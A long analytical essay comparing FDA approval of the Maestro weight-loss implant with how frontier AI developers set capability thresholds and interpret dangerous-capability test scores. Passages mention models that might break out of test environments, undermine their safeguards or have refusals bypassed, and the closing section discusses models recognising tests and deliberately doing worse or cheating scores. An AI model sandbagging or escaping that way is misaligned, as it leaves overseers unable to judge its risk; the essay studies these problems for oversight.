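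FDA was less tolerant of a permanent birth-control implant. The device prevented pregnancy over two years and caused few injuries. But X-rays showed that it had fractured in a few women, which no bench or animal test had predicted, and its long-term effects were unknown. Since women had safe and effective alternatives, FDA refused to approve it.

### The Maestro implant

The FDA had to apply most of these factors to the Maestro Rechargeable System, a weight-loss implant made by EnteroMedics. A generator under the skin of the chest sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve, blocking signals between the brain and stomach. The aim is to make patients feel full sooner and eat less.

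FDA's summary of the evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, describes two randomized trials. The first, which used an earlier version of the device, found no effect. After a year, patients with working implants lost 12.1% of their excess weight (usually the weight above some ideal for the person's height), and patients with implants set to deliver no treatment lost 12.0%. EnteroMedics suggested that patients had not used the device enough, because they had to wear external equipment for several hours a day.

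EnteroMedics then tested a rechargeable version in a second trial, ReCharge, which randomly assigned 162 patients to the working device and 77 to a sham group. The sham patients had similar incisions and received a generator that did nothing. Patients did not know which group they were in. The trial defined excess weight as weight above that at a body mass index (BMI) of 25. It had one safety target and two effectiveness targets, the second of which had two parts.

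| Result after 12 months | Maestro | Sham | Target set in advance | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse events related to the device, its implantation or the therapy | 3.7% | 0% | Below 15% with Maestro | Yes |
| Average share of excess weight lost | 24.4% | 15.9% | Maestro ahead by more than 10 percentage points, allowing for chance | No |
| Patients who lost at least 20% of their excess weight | 52.5% | 32.5% | At least 55% with Maestro | No |
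| Patients who lost at least 25% of their excess weight | 38.3% | 23.4% | At least 45% with Maestro | No |

The safety result holds even if the count includes complications of surgery in general. The rate then rises to 8.6%, but its upper 95% confidence bound, 14.1%, is still below the limit.

The main effectiveness target required the whole 95% confidence interval for Maestro's lead to be above 10 percentage points, which is harder than achieving a 10-point lead. In a trial this size, the observed lead had to be more than 15 points, and a device with a true advantage of exactly 10 points would have failed 39 times out of 40. Maestro's observed lead was 8.5 points, with an interval from 3.1 to 13.9, so it would also have missed a simpler target of a 10-point observed lead.

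Patients started with about 44 kg of excess weight on average, so those with working Maestro implants lost a little under 4 kg more than those with sham implants. Blood pressure, cholesterol and similar measures improved slightly in both groups, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. Heartburn affected 24% of patients with working implants and 4% of those with sham implants.

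In June 2014, an FDA advisory panel voted that the device's benefits outweighed its risks, and FDA approved it in January 2015. In its announcement, reprinted by ENEWSPF (2015), FDA acknowledged that the trial had missed its original endpoint. FDA said the panel had found that the 18-month results supported sustained weight loss. It said it had also considered a survey of patients' preferences.

FDA attached conditions to the approval. EnteroMedics had proposed no upper BMI limit, according to FDA's (2014) briefing for the panel, but FDA capped the approved use at a BMI of 45, the upper limit in the trial's entry criteria. FDA also required the company to follow at least 100 patients for five years.

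### What the patient survey measured

Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, surveyed 540 US adults with a BMI of at least 30 about trade-offs between features of weight-loss devices. They used discrete-choice experiments, in which people choose between invented options. For example, one device might take off more weight, while another has a lower risk of death. The FDA sponsored the survey, and most of its authors worked there.

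Researchers use these choices to calculate a score for each feature. Suppose a certain amount of extra weight loss adds 2 points to a device's score, and each extra death per 10,000 patients subtracts 1 point. People would then accept up to two extra deaths per 10,000 patients in exchange for that weight loss.

Ho and colleagues turned their results into a tool that estimates the smallest weight loss a patient would accept for a given set of risks, or the highest risk of death a patient would accept for a given weight loss. In their example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to lose about 10% of total body weight and keep it off for five years.

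Maestro compares less well with this example once the sham group's weight loss is subtracted. The trial's averages imply that patients with working implants lost a little over 9% of their body weight in a year, but the sham group lost about 6%, so the device contributed only about 3%. The trial also couldn't show whether the loss would last five years.

The risk of death was also uncertain. Nobody died in the two trials or in a 28-patient pilot study, but only 555 people received working or sham implants across the three studies. At 95% confidence, the death rate could still be as high as 1 in 185.

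This is a rough comparison with a single example, and FDA could have used the full tool with Maestro's own risks. FDA concluded that a group of patients would accept the risks for the expected weight loss. That may well be true, but only a trial can establish how much weight the device takes off and at what risk, because a survey measures just the trade-offs people would accept.

RTI International, whose health research unit worked on the survey, called this the first time a patient-preference study had affected the approval of a new device. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* later counted five completed device decisions that included patient-preference information. It attributed the slow uptake partly to uncertainty about how to design suitable studies.

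### Was the target wrong, or did FDA drop it?

On a favourable reading, FDA corrected a crude criterion. The law requires it to weigh benefits against risks, and a trial's endpoint is only one piece of evidence. The 10-point margin reflected a view of what would be clinically meaningful, but patients may reasonably disagree about that. Gastric bypass surgery leads to far more weight loss, but it can cause bleeding, infection and perforation. Someone who fears these might prefer a weaker treatment with fewer serious complications.

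The timing also shows that FDA did not invent its general approach to rescue Maestro. It approved the trial's design in March 2011 and issued the first version of its benefit-risk guidance in March 2012, before any patient had reached the 12-month visit.

On a less favourable reading, FDA abandoned the criterion when it became inconvenient. The margin was meant to be the smallest effect worth having, and Maestro fell short of it. Maestro also missed both parts of the second target, and the earlier version of the device had shown no benefit. Managed Care's *Latest Weight Loss Device Comes With a Hefty Price*, written for health insurers and others who pay for treatment, describes the 18-month results as having "salvaged the application".

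The 18-month results were weaker evidence than the 12-month ones. Maestro's lead grew to 13.5 points, but mainly because the sham group regained weight. *Sustained Weight Loss with Vagal Nerve Blockade but Not with Sham* notes that this happened even though blinding continued past the 12-month visit. However, the researchers began telling patients their group assignments once the last patient had completed that visit, so patients who joined late could have found out well before month 18.

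The 18-month figures also cover only 72% of the Maestro group and 55% of the sham group. Sixteen Maestro patients had their implants removed between the two visits, 12 of them by their own decision. If the patients who left had been losing less weight than those who stayed, the average for the remaining patients would make the device look better than it was. Even if the missing patients didn't bias the 18-month result, it would have failed the original test because its confidence interval, 5.7 to 21.3 points, included values below 10.

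FDA also approved the Avalus heart valve after it missed a limit, but for a different reason. It argued that the valve probably did not cause the bleeding, whereas with Maestro it accepted a smaller benefit than the trial had set out to show.

That can be a legitimate decision, but FDA then needs a new minimum that doesn't just come from the result it is judging. The survey could supply one. Ho and colleagues write that FDA was using their tool to define minimum effectiveness for new weight-loss devices, so future applicants could know the standard before starting a trial. Maestro's trial plan had no such minimum, so FDA applied the survey to a result it already knew.

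FDA's case is therefore strongest on safety and patient choice, and weakest on whether the device worked well enough to justify surgery. Insurers had to decide for themselves whether it did. Managed Care cited a news report that put the price at $15,000 per patient, and expected insurers to look beyond the 18-month results to the rest of FDA's documents, which recorded every missed target.

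## The thresholds frontier AI developers set in advance

Frontier AI developers also write rules before they test a model. Most of these rules describe which capabilities would require the company to add safeguards. The companies write far less about how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place, which is what a device maker's criteria specify.

### Four frameworks

The frameworks from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all cover chemical and biological weapons, but they differ on other risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers cyberattack and AI that speeds up AI research. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, covers all of these, plus nuclear and radiological weapons and large-scale manipulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, also has thresholds for sabotage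 by AI systems and automated research, but no separate one for cyberattack. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also covers cyberattack and loss of control.

All four companies have a threshold that applies when a model could help relatively unskilled people make weapons.

| Company and threshold | What the model can do | What the company must then do | Risk that may remain |
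|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Secure the model's weights, and add safeguards against misuse before external release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google, "CBRN uplift level 1" | Give attackers with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | Secure the weights, add safeguards, assess the residual risk and write a safety case | An "acceptable level" |
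| Anthropic, "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" | "Significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including filters for dangerous requests | A "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm (a recommendation for the whole industry) |
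| Meta, "High" | "Substantially contribute to any threat scenario associated with a catastrophic outcome" | Tighten access to the weights, and release only with validated safeguards | No more than that of a model rated "moderate or lower" |

"Counterfactual" assistance is help beyond what the novices could have found without the model. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, a model can't stay below the threshold merely because rival models already give the same help. Both companies consider rival models later, when they judge the remaining risk.

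Meta's threshold depends on its list of threat scenarios. In one of them, small groups with low or moderate skill become able to complete complex chemical or biological procedures.

OpenAI and Meta also have a higher threshold, called Critical. OpenAI uses High for abilities that significantly increase an existing danger and Critical for abilities that create a new kind of danger. A model is High for cyberattack if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because it might break out of the developer's test environment. Device makers rarely have this problem, because a pump still being built isn't connected to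 a patient.

Google added some lower thresholds in April 2026. These "tracked capability levels" cover models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm.

Some dangers have no threshold. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions, including that OpenAI can measure it. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings. It also has none for a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, although OpenAI considers that ability when judging those safeguards. Under ISO 14971, by contrast, manufacturers cannot leave out a risk just because it is hard to measure.

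### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which are defined by how much risk is too much. A company setting a risk threshold might decide, for instance, that its model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

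"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people care about, but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. It therefore recommends that companies choose a risk threshold first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. It also argues that regulators, not companies, should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

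In an invented example, a company decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. It estimates that ten groups a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help, so each group's chance of success may rise by at most 1 in 100,000. Experts then judge which abilities would help a group that much. They might choose the ability to explain why a pathogen culture keeps failing, and the company would make that its capability threshold.

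Testers can now check for the ability without estimating the number of attackers each time, but the threshold still depends on that number. If 100 groups would try instead of ten, the acceptable increase in each group's chance of success is only 1 in a million, so the company should set a lower capability threshold. Publishing the calculation would let outsiders challenge the estimate of ten groups.

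None of the thresholds in the table includes a probability of harm. Google's comes close, since "expected harm" normally means probability multiplied by severity, but Google does not say how much additional expected harm is too much. Meta assigns its "risk thresholds" according to how far a model could contribute to a threat scenario, which makes them closer to capability thresholds in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's sense.

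OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This specifies a severity, but a risk threshold also needs a probability, which OpenAI does not state.

Even the severity of the harm a framework covers seems to have little effect on where OpenAI puts its thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That financial figure is hundreds of times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, but the two documents describe the threshold for helping novices make biological weapons in almost the same words.

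If OpenAI had started from an amount of harm, such different amounts would probably have led to different thresholds. It more likely chose a kind of ability that its experts found alarming. That may be sensible, since someone who can make a known pathogen might kill 50 people or many thousands. But it means nobody can work out from the threshold how much risk OpenAI is willing to accept.

### What the EU code requires

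The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for companies to set criteria closer to a device maker's. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it in 2025, while Meta declined.

For the main large-scale risks, which the code calls systemic, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what its models can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory may also include estimates of risk in the tiers. It must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risks are acceptable, both individually and together. Device makers must similarly evaluate overall residual risk.

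The company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must first act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting who can use the model, or withdrawing a model already on the market.

The company must also leave a safety margin between the measured result and the level it treats as dangerous. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the tests may have failed to bring out its full ability, and that people may get around the safeguards. The code does not specify how large the margin should be.

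OpenAI has added a margin by reversing the burden of proof, treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. The test for heart valves also put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but a statistician could calculate how strict that test was. The strictness of OpenAI's rule can't be calculated, because it depends on how much evidence the company's staff want before they feel sure.

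Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to get some warning before its next full assessment. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If it decides that the model is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This could be reasonable if the original test turned out to be too easy, but it also lets Google move a limit after seeing the result, which device makers try to prevent by writing their criteria first.

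The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer. Anthropic removed it in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the gap between a model and a threshold should be. That is a fair reason to distrust the sixfold figure, but without a number, a shrinking gap is harder to notice.

The EU code therefore works much like ISO 14971. It requires companies to have criteria and follow them, but lets each company choose its own.

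### How much risk may remain

A capability threshold resembles a software safety class under the original IEC 62304. The AI developer first assesses what the model could help someone do without safeguards, then uses the answer to decide which safeguards to add. However, a pump with class C software must also meet its maker's criteria for acceptable risk once the safeguards are in place. AI developers mostly use general phrases to describe how much risk is acceptable at that stage.

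OpenAI's standard for safeguards is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon. If 100 people try each year, one succeeds, and if 10,000 try, 100 succeed. Two reviewers could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether OpenAI had sufficiently minimized the risk.

Under OpenAI's procedure, staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards for each, set a level of effectiveness that each safeguard should reach, and assess the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then decides whether it is confident in the safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's top leadership, which makes the final decision. The procedure has no rule connecting the effectiveness of the safeguards to a tolerable amount of harm.

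OpenAI announced this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is right about the overall standard but a little harsh on the procedure, because each safeguard has a written target that staff can fail to meet.

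It is harder to tell what Google means by an "acceptable level" of risk. According to its glossary, the capability thresholds determine which levels of residual risk are acceptable. But those thresholds describe what a model could do without safeguards, so they can't show how much risk is acceptable once the safeguards are working. Google does list factors it will consider, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often people have tried similar misuse before. It also acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

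Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Its framework doesn't require it to first reduce those risks as far as practicable, which device makers must do before they can use benefits to justify a risk.

Anthropic's "strong argument" is more informative because Anthropic specifies which attackers the argument must cover. For the threshold in the table, they are individuals and relatively small teams. For models that could replace the world's leading weapons specialists, they are well-funded groups, and for fully automated research, they are groups backed by powerful states. A reviewer would still not know how strong the argument has to be or how large an increase in likelihood counts as "significant".

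Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and writes that outside bodies should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. It presents the standard as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the standard for the threshold in the table, but does not guarantee it.

Meta has the most testable standard of the four. Its safeguards must reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model, meaning one that could not substantially contribute to any of the threat scenarios. People may disagree about what "substantially" means, but staff could test the model against the same scenario before and after adding the safeguards. Device makers similarly re-estimate a risk after adding a protective measure.

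Meta's rules for Critical models are less clear. A model can be Critical because it poses a risk that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned type of release. Meta may release such a model only if mitigations bring the risk down, so presumably it would have to change the release plan. It may continue developing a Critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which it does not define in its table of thresholds. Meta promises to protect the weights of Critical models only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". That wording could excuse Meta from any large expense, whereas ISO allows cost to be considered only where it affects people's health.

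Developers could replace these phrases with precise criteria that don't include a probability. Nobody knows the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack, which is a good argument against demanding a numerical limit, since the number would only look rigorous. But many of the criteria device makers use have no probability in them. For example, a device that must stay safe when any single part fails either meets that rule or doesn't. An AI developer could write a similar rule that no single trick for getting past a model's refusals may also get past the system that monitors its users.

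### Why Anthropic does not name its tests in advance

Anthropic used to specify its evaluations in advance. In October 2024, it replaced this with a requirement to make a positive case that a model is far enough below each threshold. Anthropic said that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or indicate danger well before a model has the capability of concern, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. In its current policy, Anthropic adds that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards future models will need.

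Anthropic's thresholds show how hard it is to write these rules early. The 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that the abilities it had described did not require stronger safeguards and made them a trigger for further testing instead.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has also changed. A model can cross it either by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by contributing to a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one. Suppose that developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and that better methods make each unit of computing power three times as useful. Together, these give a ninefold improvement each year, so the doubled pace would mean an 81-fold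 improvement (9 × 9) in a single year.

In July 2026, Anthropic decided that this threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but something else, such as a shortage of chips, slowed it down by the same amount. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Some of these changes are probably honest corrections, but a company could use the same process to move a threshold just as its models approached it. Anthropic's public list of changes at least lets outsiders look for that pattern.

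Other developers also leave room for judgment. OpenAI sets scores in advance for its automated tests, and reaching one indicates that a model *may* have crossed a threshold, but the Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence. Meta has no fixed set of evaluations and chooses them based on a model's capabilities and the latest research.

Device makers can partly solve Anthropic's problem by leaving specific limits out of the company policy and putting them in the plan for each device. An AI developer could likewise keep tests out of its general policy and choose the tests and pass marks for each new model shortly before testing it. Anthropic's reasons explain why a long-lasting policy shouldn't list specific tests, but they are much less persuasive as reasons not to write such a plan for a single model. Anthropic's policy does not require one.

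A company can also set a threshold in advance but decide on the response later. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model. Its framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattack. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Four weeks later, the company was still working on a framework for the safety evidence it thought developers should need before continuing a frontier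 training run, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

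## From test scores to a finding about capability

Before a developer can compare a model with a capability threshold, it has to work out what it can conclude about the model's ability from a test score. Engineers who test single-use medical devices have a similar problem. They can't test every unit the factory will make, so they have to decide how many tested units must work before they can trust the rest.

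### How much a clean result proves

Eubanks (2010), in *Determining Reliability Requirements and Testing Costs in the Early Stages*, takes the example of an auto-injector that patients will use once, at home, and that has to be 95% reliable. If its true reliability is R, the chance that n injectors in a row all work is R^n. The engineers choose n so that a product no better than the limit would rarely pass. For a confidence C, R^n must be no more than 1 − C, which gives:

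n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C and R both at 95%, the formula gives 58.4, so 59 injectors must all work. Quality Digest describes this formula, the success run theorem, as one of the most common ways to justify a sample size for pass-or-fail tests. At the same confidence, the required sample rises to 299 units for 99% reliability and 2,995 for 99.9%. Allowing one failure at the original 95% levels raises it from 59 to 93. In Eubanks's example, the project manager adds that marketing wants none of the injectors to fail, but no sample can show that none will.

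The same calculation applies to dangerous-capability evaluations, except that it counts the model's successes instead of the device's failures. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each require finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw, and it solves none. Its observed success rate is zero, but the 95% upper bound on its true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A model that could solve 14% of such tasks would still fail all 20 about one time in 20. To bring the bound below 1%, the developer would need to run 299 tasks with no successes.

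Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to public sets of harmful requests. One widely used set has 520 prompts, so if a model gives no harmful answers, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This result is useful evidence against a flaw that causes harm in 1% of answers, but almost no evidence against one that causes harm in one answer in 10,000, because a model with that rarer flaw would still give no harmful answers to the 520 prompts 95% of the time.

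### Why AI tasks are poor samples

The formula assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the same population. Injectors come fairly close to meeting this assumption if the engineers take them from several production batches, but repeated runs of an AI model on the same task do not.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent built on GPT-5, with a time horizon of a little over two hours, always solved around a third of the tasks of about that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the variation in results was therefore between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task.

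METR runs each task six times. If a model failed all six runs on each of 20 tasks, counting 120 independent failures would give an upper bound of 2.5% on its success rate, which is too low if runs of the same task are correlated. If the outcome depended entirely on the task, there would be only 20 independent observations, and the bound would be 14%. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. For a pattern of results like GPT-5's, ρ would be about two-thirds if the tasks with mixed results succeeded half the time. The 120 runs would then be equivalent to about 28 independent runs, and the bound would be roughly 10%. Kaur treats replacing the actual number of runs with an effective number as an approximation, and recommends a statistical model of the correlation for the reported bound.

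Developers sometimes publish too little for anyone to make the correction. In Kaur's example, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts for its 2023 model Claude 2, but reported only that four prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Users receive individual responses, but a reader can calculate only the failure rate per prompt, not per response.

Dangerous tasks also tend to have several steps. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two Google models on a four-step task. They ran each model ten times on each step, starting from a prepared state, and each model failed all 40 of its runs. They estimated that the chance of completing the whole task in one trial was below one in 2,700.

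*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, those 40 failed runs support at least 169 attempts within that limit, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, they support only ten. A developer that reports the 40 failures without saying how much progress an attacker loses after a failed attempt leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret them.

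Even these figures hold only if the steps have no hidden cause in common. A model with a 10% chance of passing each of two steps passes both 1% of the time if the outcomes are independent. If success at each step depends only on whether the model can do one particular trick, it passes both 10% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also warn that an agent may reach states that the testers did not prepare, or find a route that skips a step.

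Nobody has a list of all the tasks attackers might try, so testers can't draw a random sample of them, and a confidence bound on a score doesn't cover the errors that result. The tasks testers do have are usually tidier than real work. METR's are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so scores would overstate how well a model would do in real attacks. But a test set can also miss the one kind of target at which the model excels, and a low score would then be falsely reassuring.

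### Elicitation, tools and attempts

Testers can raise a model's score without changing its underlying ability. They can write better prompts, give the model tools such as a command line, train it briefly on similar tasks, or allow it more time and attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in a test and the best performance such efforts could produce.

The gap between a model's test score and its capability can be large. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on some multi-step tasks, changing the elicitation method affected results much more than changing the model version. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger budgets for working through a problem and let them resubmit answers, but used only one simple software set-up. It describes its results as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate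 methods might do better.

Suppose the model that solved 0 of 20 tasks had only a chat window. The testers then give it a command line and a program that feeds it error messages, and it solves six. The 14% bound was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the model with a chat window, and an attacker wouldn't be limited to one. An injector doesn't have this problem, since it delivers the same dose regardless of the skill of the engineer holding it.

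Repeated attempts can also raise the chance of success. If a model has a 14% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts 78% of the time. But if the model either can or can't do the task, as with two-thirds of the tasks in METR's GPT-5 example, ten attempts are hardly better than one. Testers can avoid guessing which case applies by giving the model as many attempts as a realistic attacker would have and counting a task as solved if any attempt works.

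Anthropic's 2025 policy specified what elicitation had to cover. Staff had to test versions of the model without the safety training that might hide an ability, since attackers could steal the weights or trick the model into answering. They had to consider the extra training, software and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker, and allow for improvements in the months after the test, which Anthropic admitted were very difficult to estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a different developer's framework that also ties elicitation to attackers' resources. The assessors gave the framework credit for this but wanted to know what resources it assumed and how much computing power the developer would use for extra training.

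METR separates elicitation from measurement. Its staff choose the software set-up and fix spurious failures on a small group of development tasks, then run the model on a larger, separate group. This prevents them from tuning the set-up to the tasks that produce the final score.

Testers need to know whether their methods would reveal a dangerous ability if the model had one. Kaur recommends trying them on a reference model that is known to have it. In an invented example, an expert's campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to a ninth. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure cuts the odds only to two-thirds. The success rate against dangerous models is the same in both cases, so developers who report only that rate don't show how much a failure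 lowers the odds. Kaur adds that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100.

### The human comparison group

Some evaluations measure what people can do with a model's help. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a threat simulation in which novices carry out the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without it. The result is the difference between the two groups' performance, so it depends as much on the people without the model as on those with it.

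Suppose 9 of 30 novices succeed with the model and 3 of 30 succeed without it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 40 points. If the unaided group had little reason to try hard, the estimate is too high. If the developer recruited biology graduates for both groups, the estimate may be too low for real novices, because the graduates already knew what the model could have taught them.

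Human performance also affects tests in which a model works alone. METR measures the difficulty of most tasks by how long skilled contractors take to complete them. The contractors average about five years of relevant experience, but they start each task without the background knowledge of someone already working on the project. METR therefore thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need.

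An alternative is to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls below that of the humans. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gets the figure in its title from this kind of comparison for Claude Opus 4.5. Its author acknowledges in the discussion that the figure drops to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, but adds that this better human baseline delays the estimated date of human-level performance by less than a year. The choice of comparison group can therefore greatly change the finding about a particular model, even though it may not change the long-run trend much.

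### Ruling out a capability

A developer can fail to find a dangerous ability because the model doesn't have it or because the test was too weak. To rule the ability out, the developer has to show, at a stated level of confidence, that the model's ability is below the threshold.

In the example below, a developer treats a model as dangerous if it can solve at least 20% of a certain kind of task. Each bound has 95% confidence and assumes 20 independent tasks.

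| Tasks solved out of 20 | Lower bound | Upper bound | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 13.9% | Below the threshold |
| 1 | 0.3% | 21.6% | Inconclusive |
| 4 | 7.1% | 40.1% | Inconclusive |
| 7 | 17.7% | 55.8% | Inconclusive |
| 8 | 21.7% | 60.6% | Above the threshold |

Every score from one to seven is inconclusive. A developer that adds safeguards only when it has shown that a model is dangerous would add none before releasing a model that solved seven tasks, while a developer that adds safeguards unless it has ruled out the danger would add them after a single success.

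These two rules also give developers opposite incentives. Under the first, a company that runs fewer tests finds fewer dangers and has to do less about them. Under the second, weak testing leads to more safeguards, so a company that wants fewer safeguards has a reason to test well.

Anthropic used the second rule in its 2025 policy. It had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it had strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills. In the policy, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either.

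In May 2025, Anthropic applied its "ASL-3" protections, a stronger set of safeguards against weapons-related misuse and theft of the weights, to Claude Opus 4, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. It did rule out the need for the next level of protection. It planned to keep testing and said it might remove the safeguards if it found that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing earlier because it thought its upcoming models were increasingly likely to need the protections.

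This precaution had fairly minor drawbacks. The main new safeguard was a system of classifiers, smaller programs that check requests and answers for a narrow range of weapons-related content. Anthropic reported that the classifiers used a moderate amount of extra computing power and might sometimes block legitimate questions. Treating "not ruled out" as "crossed" would be harder to justify if the required response were to cancel the release.

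### Weighing a missed danger against a false alarm

A developer can make that trade-off explicit. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards, divided by the loss from adding those safeguards to a model that didn't need them. The developer should add the safeguards whenever the odds that the model is dangerous are higher than 1 to L. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add them whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%.

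Suppose that before the test, the developer thinks the model is as likely to be dangerous as not. For simplicity, assume a dangerous model would solve 20% of the tasks and an acceptable one 2%. The model solves 0 of 20. A dangerous model would do this 1.2% of the time (0.8^20) and an acceptable one 67% of the time (0.98^20). Dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 1 to 58, or a 1.7% chance that the model is dangerous.

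The developer should still add the safeguards if L is 100, but could release the model without them if L is 20. If the model failed three more tasks, the odds would fall below 1 to 100, so a slightly larger test could have justified release without the safeguards even with L at 100.

The sample needed grows very quickly as the performance of dangerous and acceptable models becomes more similar. If a dangerous model would solve 2% of the tasks and an acceptable one 1%, the developer needs to see the tested model fail 454 tasks in a row. Kaur, who derives the same rule, calculates that distinguishing a harm rate of one in 10,000 from half that rate would take about 92,000 harm-free results.

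The developer has to supply both L and the starting odds, and can choose them to get the answer it wants. In the 20-task example, a developer that started with a one in ten chance of danger would end up with odds of about 1 to 520 and could release the model even with L at 100. But a developer that doesn't state these numbers still makes a judgment about them when it decides whether to release. It should write them down before the test, for the same reason that device makers set their criteria early.

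### When a model may recognise the test

The calculation above assumes that the model tries to solve the tasks. Models may be able to recognise that they are being tested, and may then do worse than they could. This possibility casts much more doubt on a low score than on a high one, because a model that solves a hard task has shown that it can, provided the testers have checked that it didn't cheat. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for runs in which the agent got the score without doing the task as intended.

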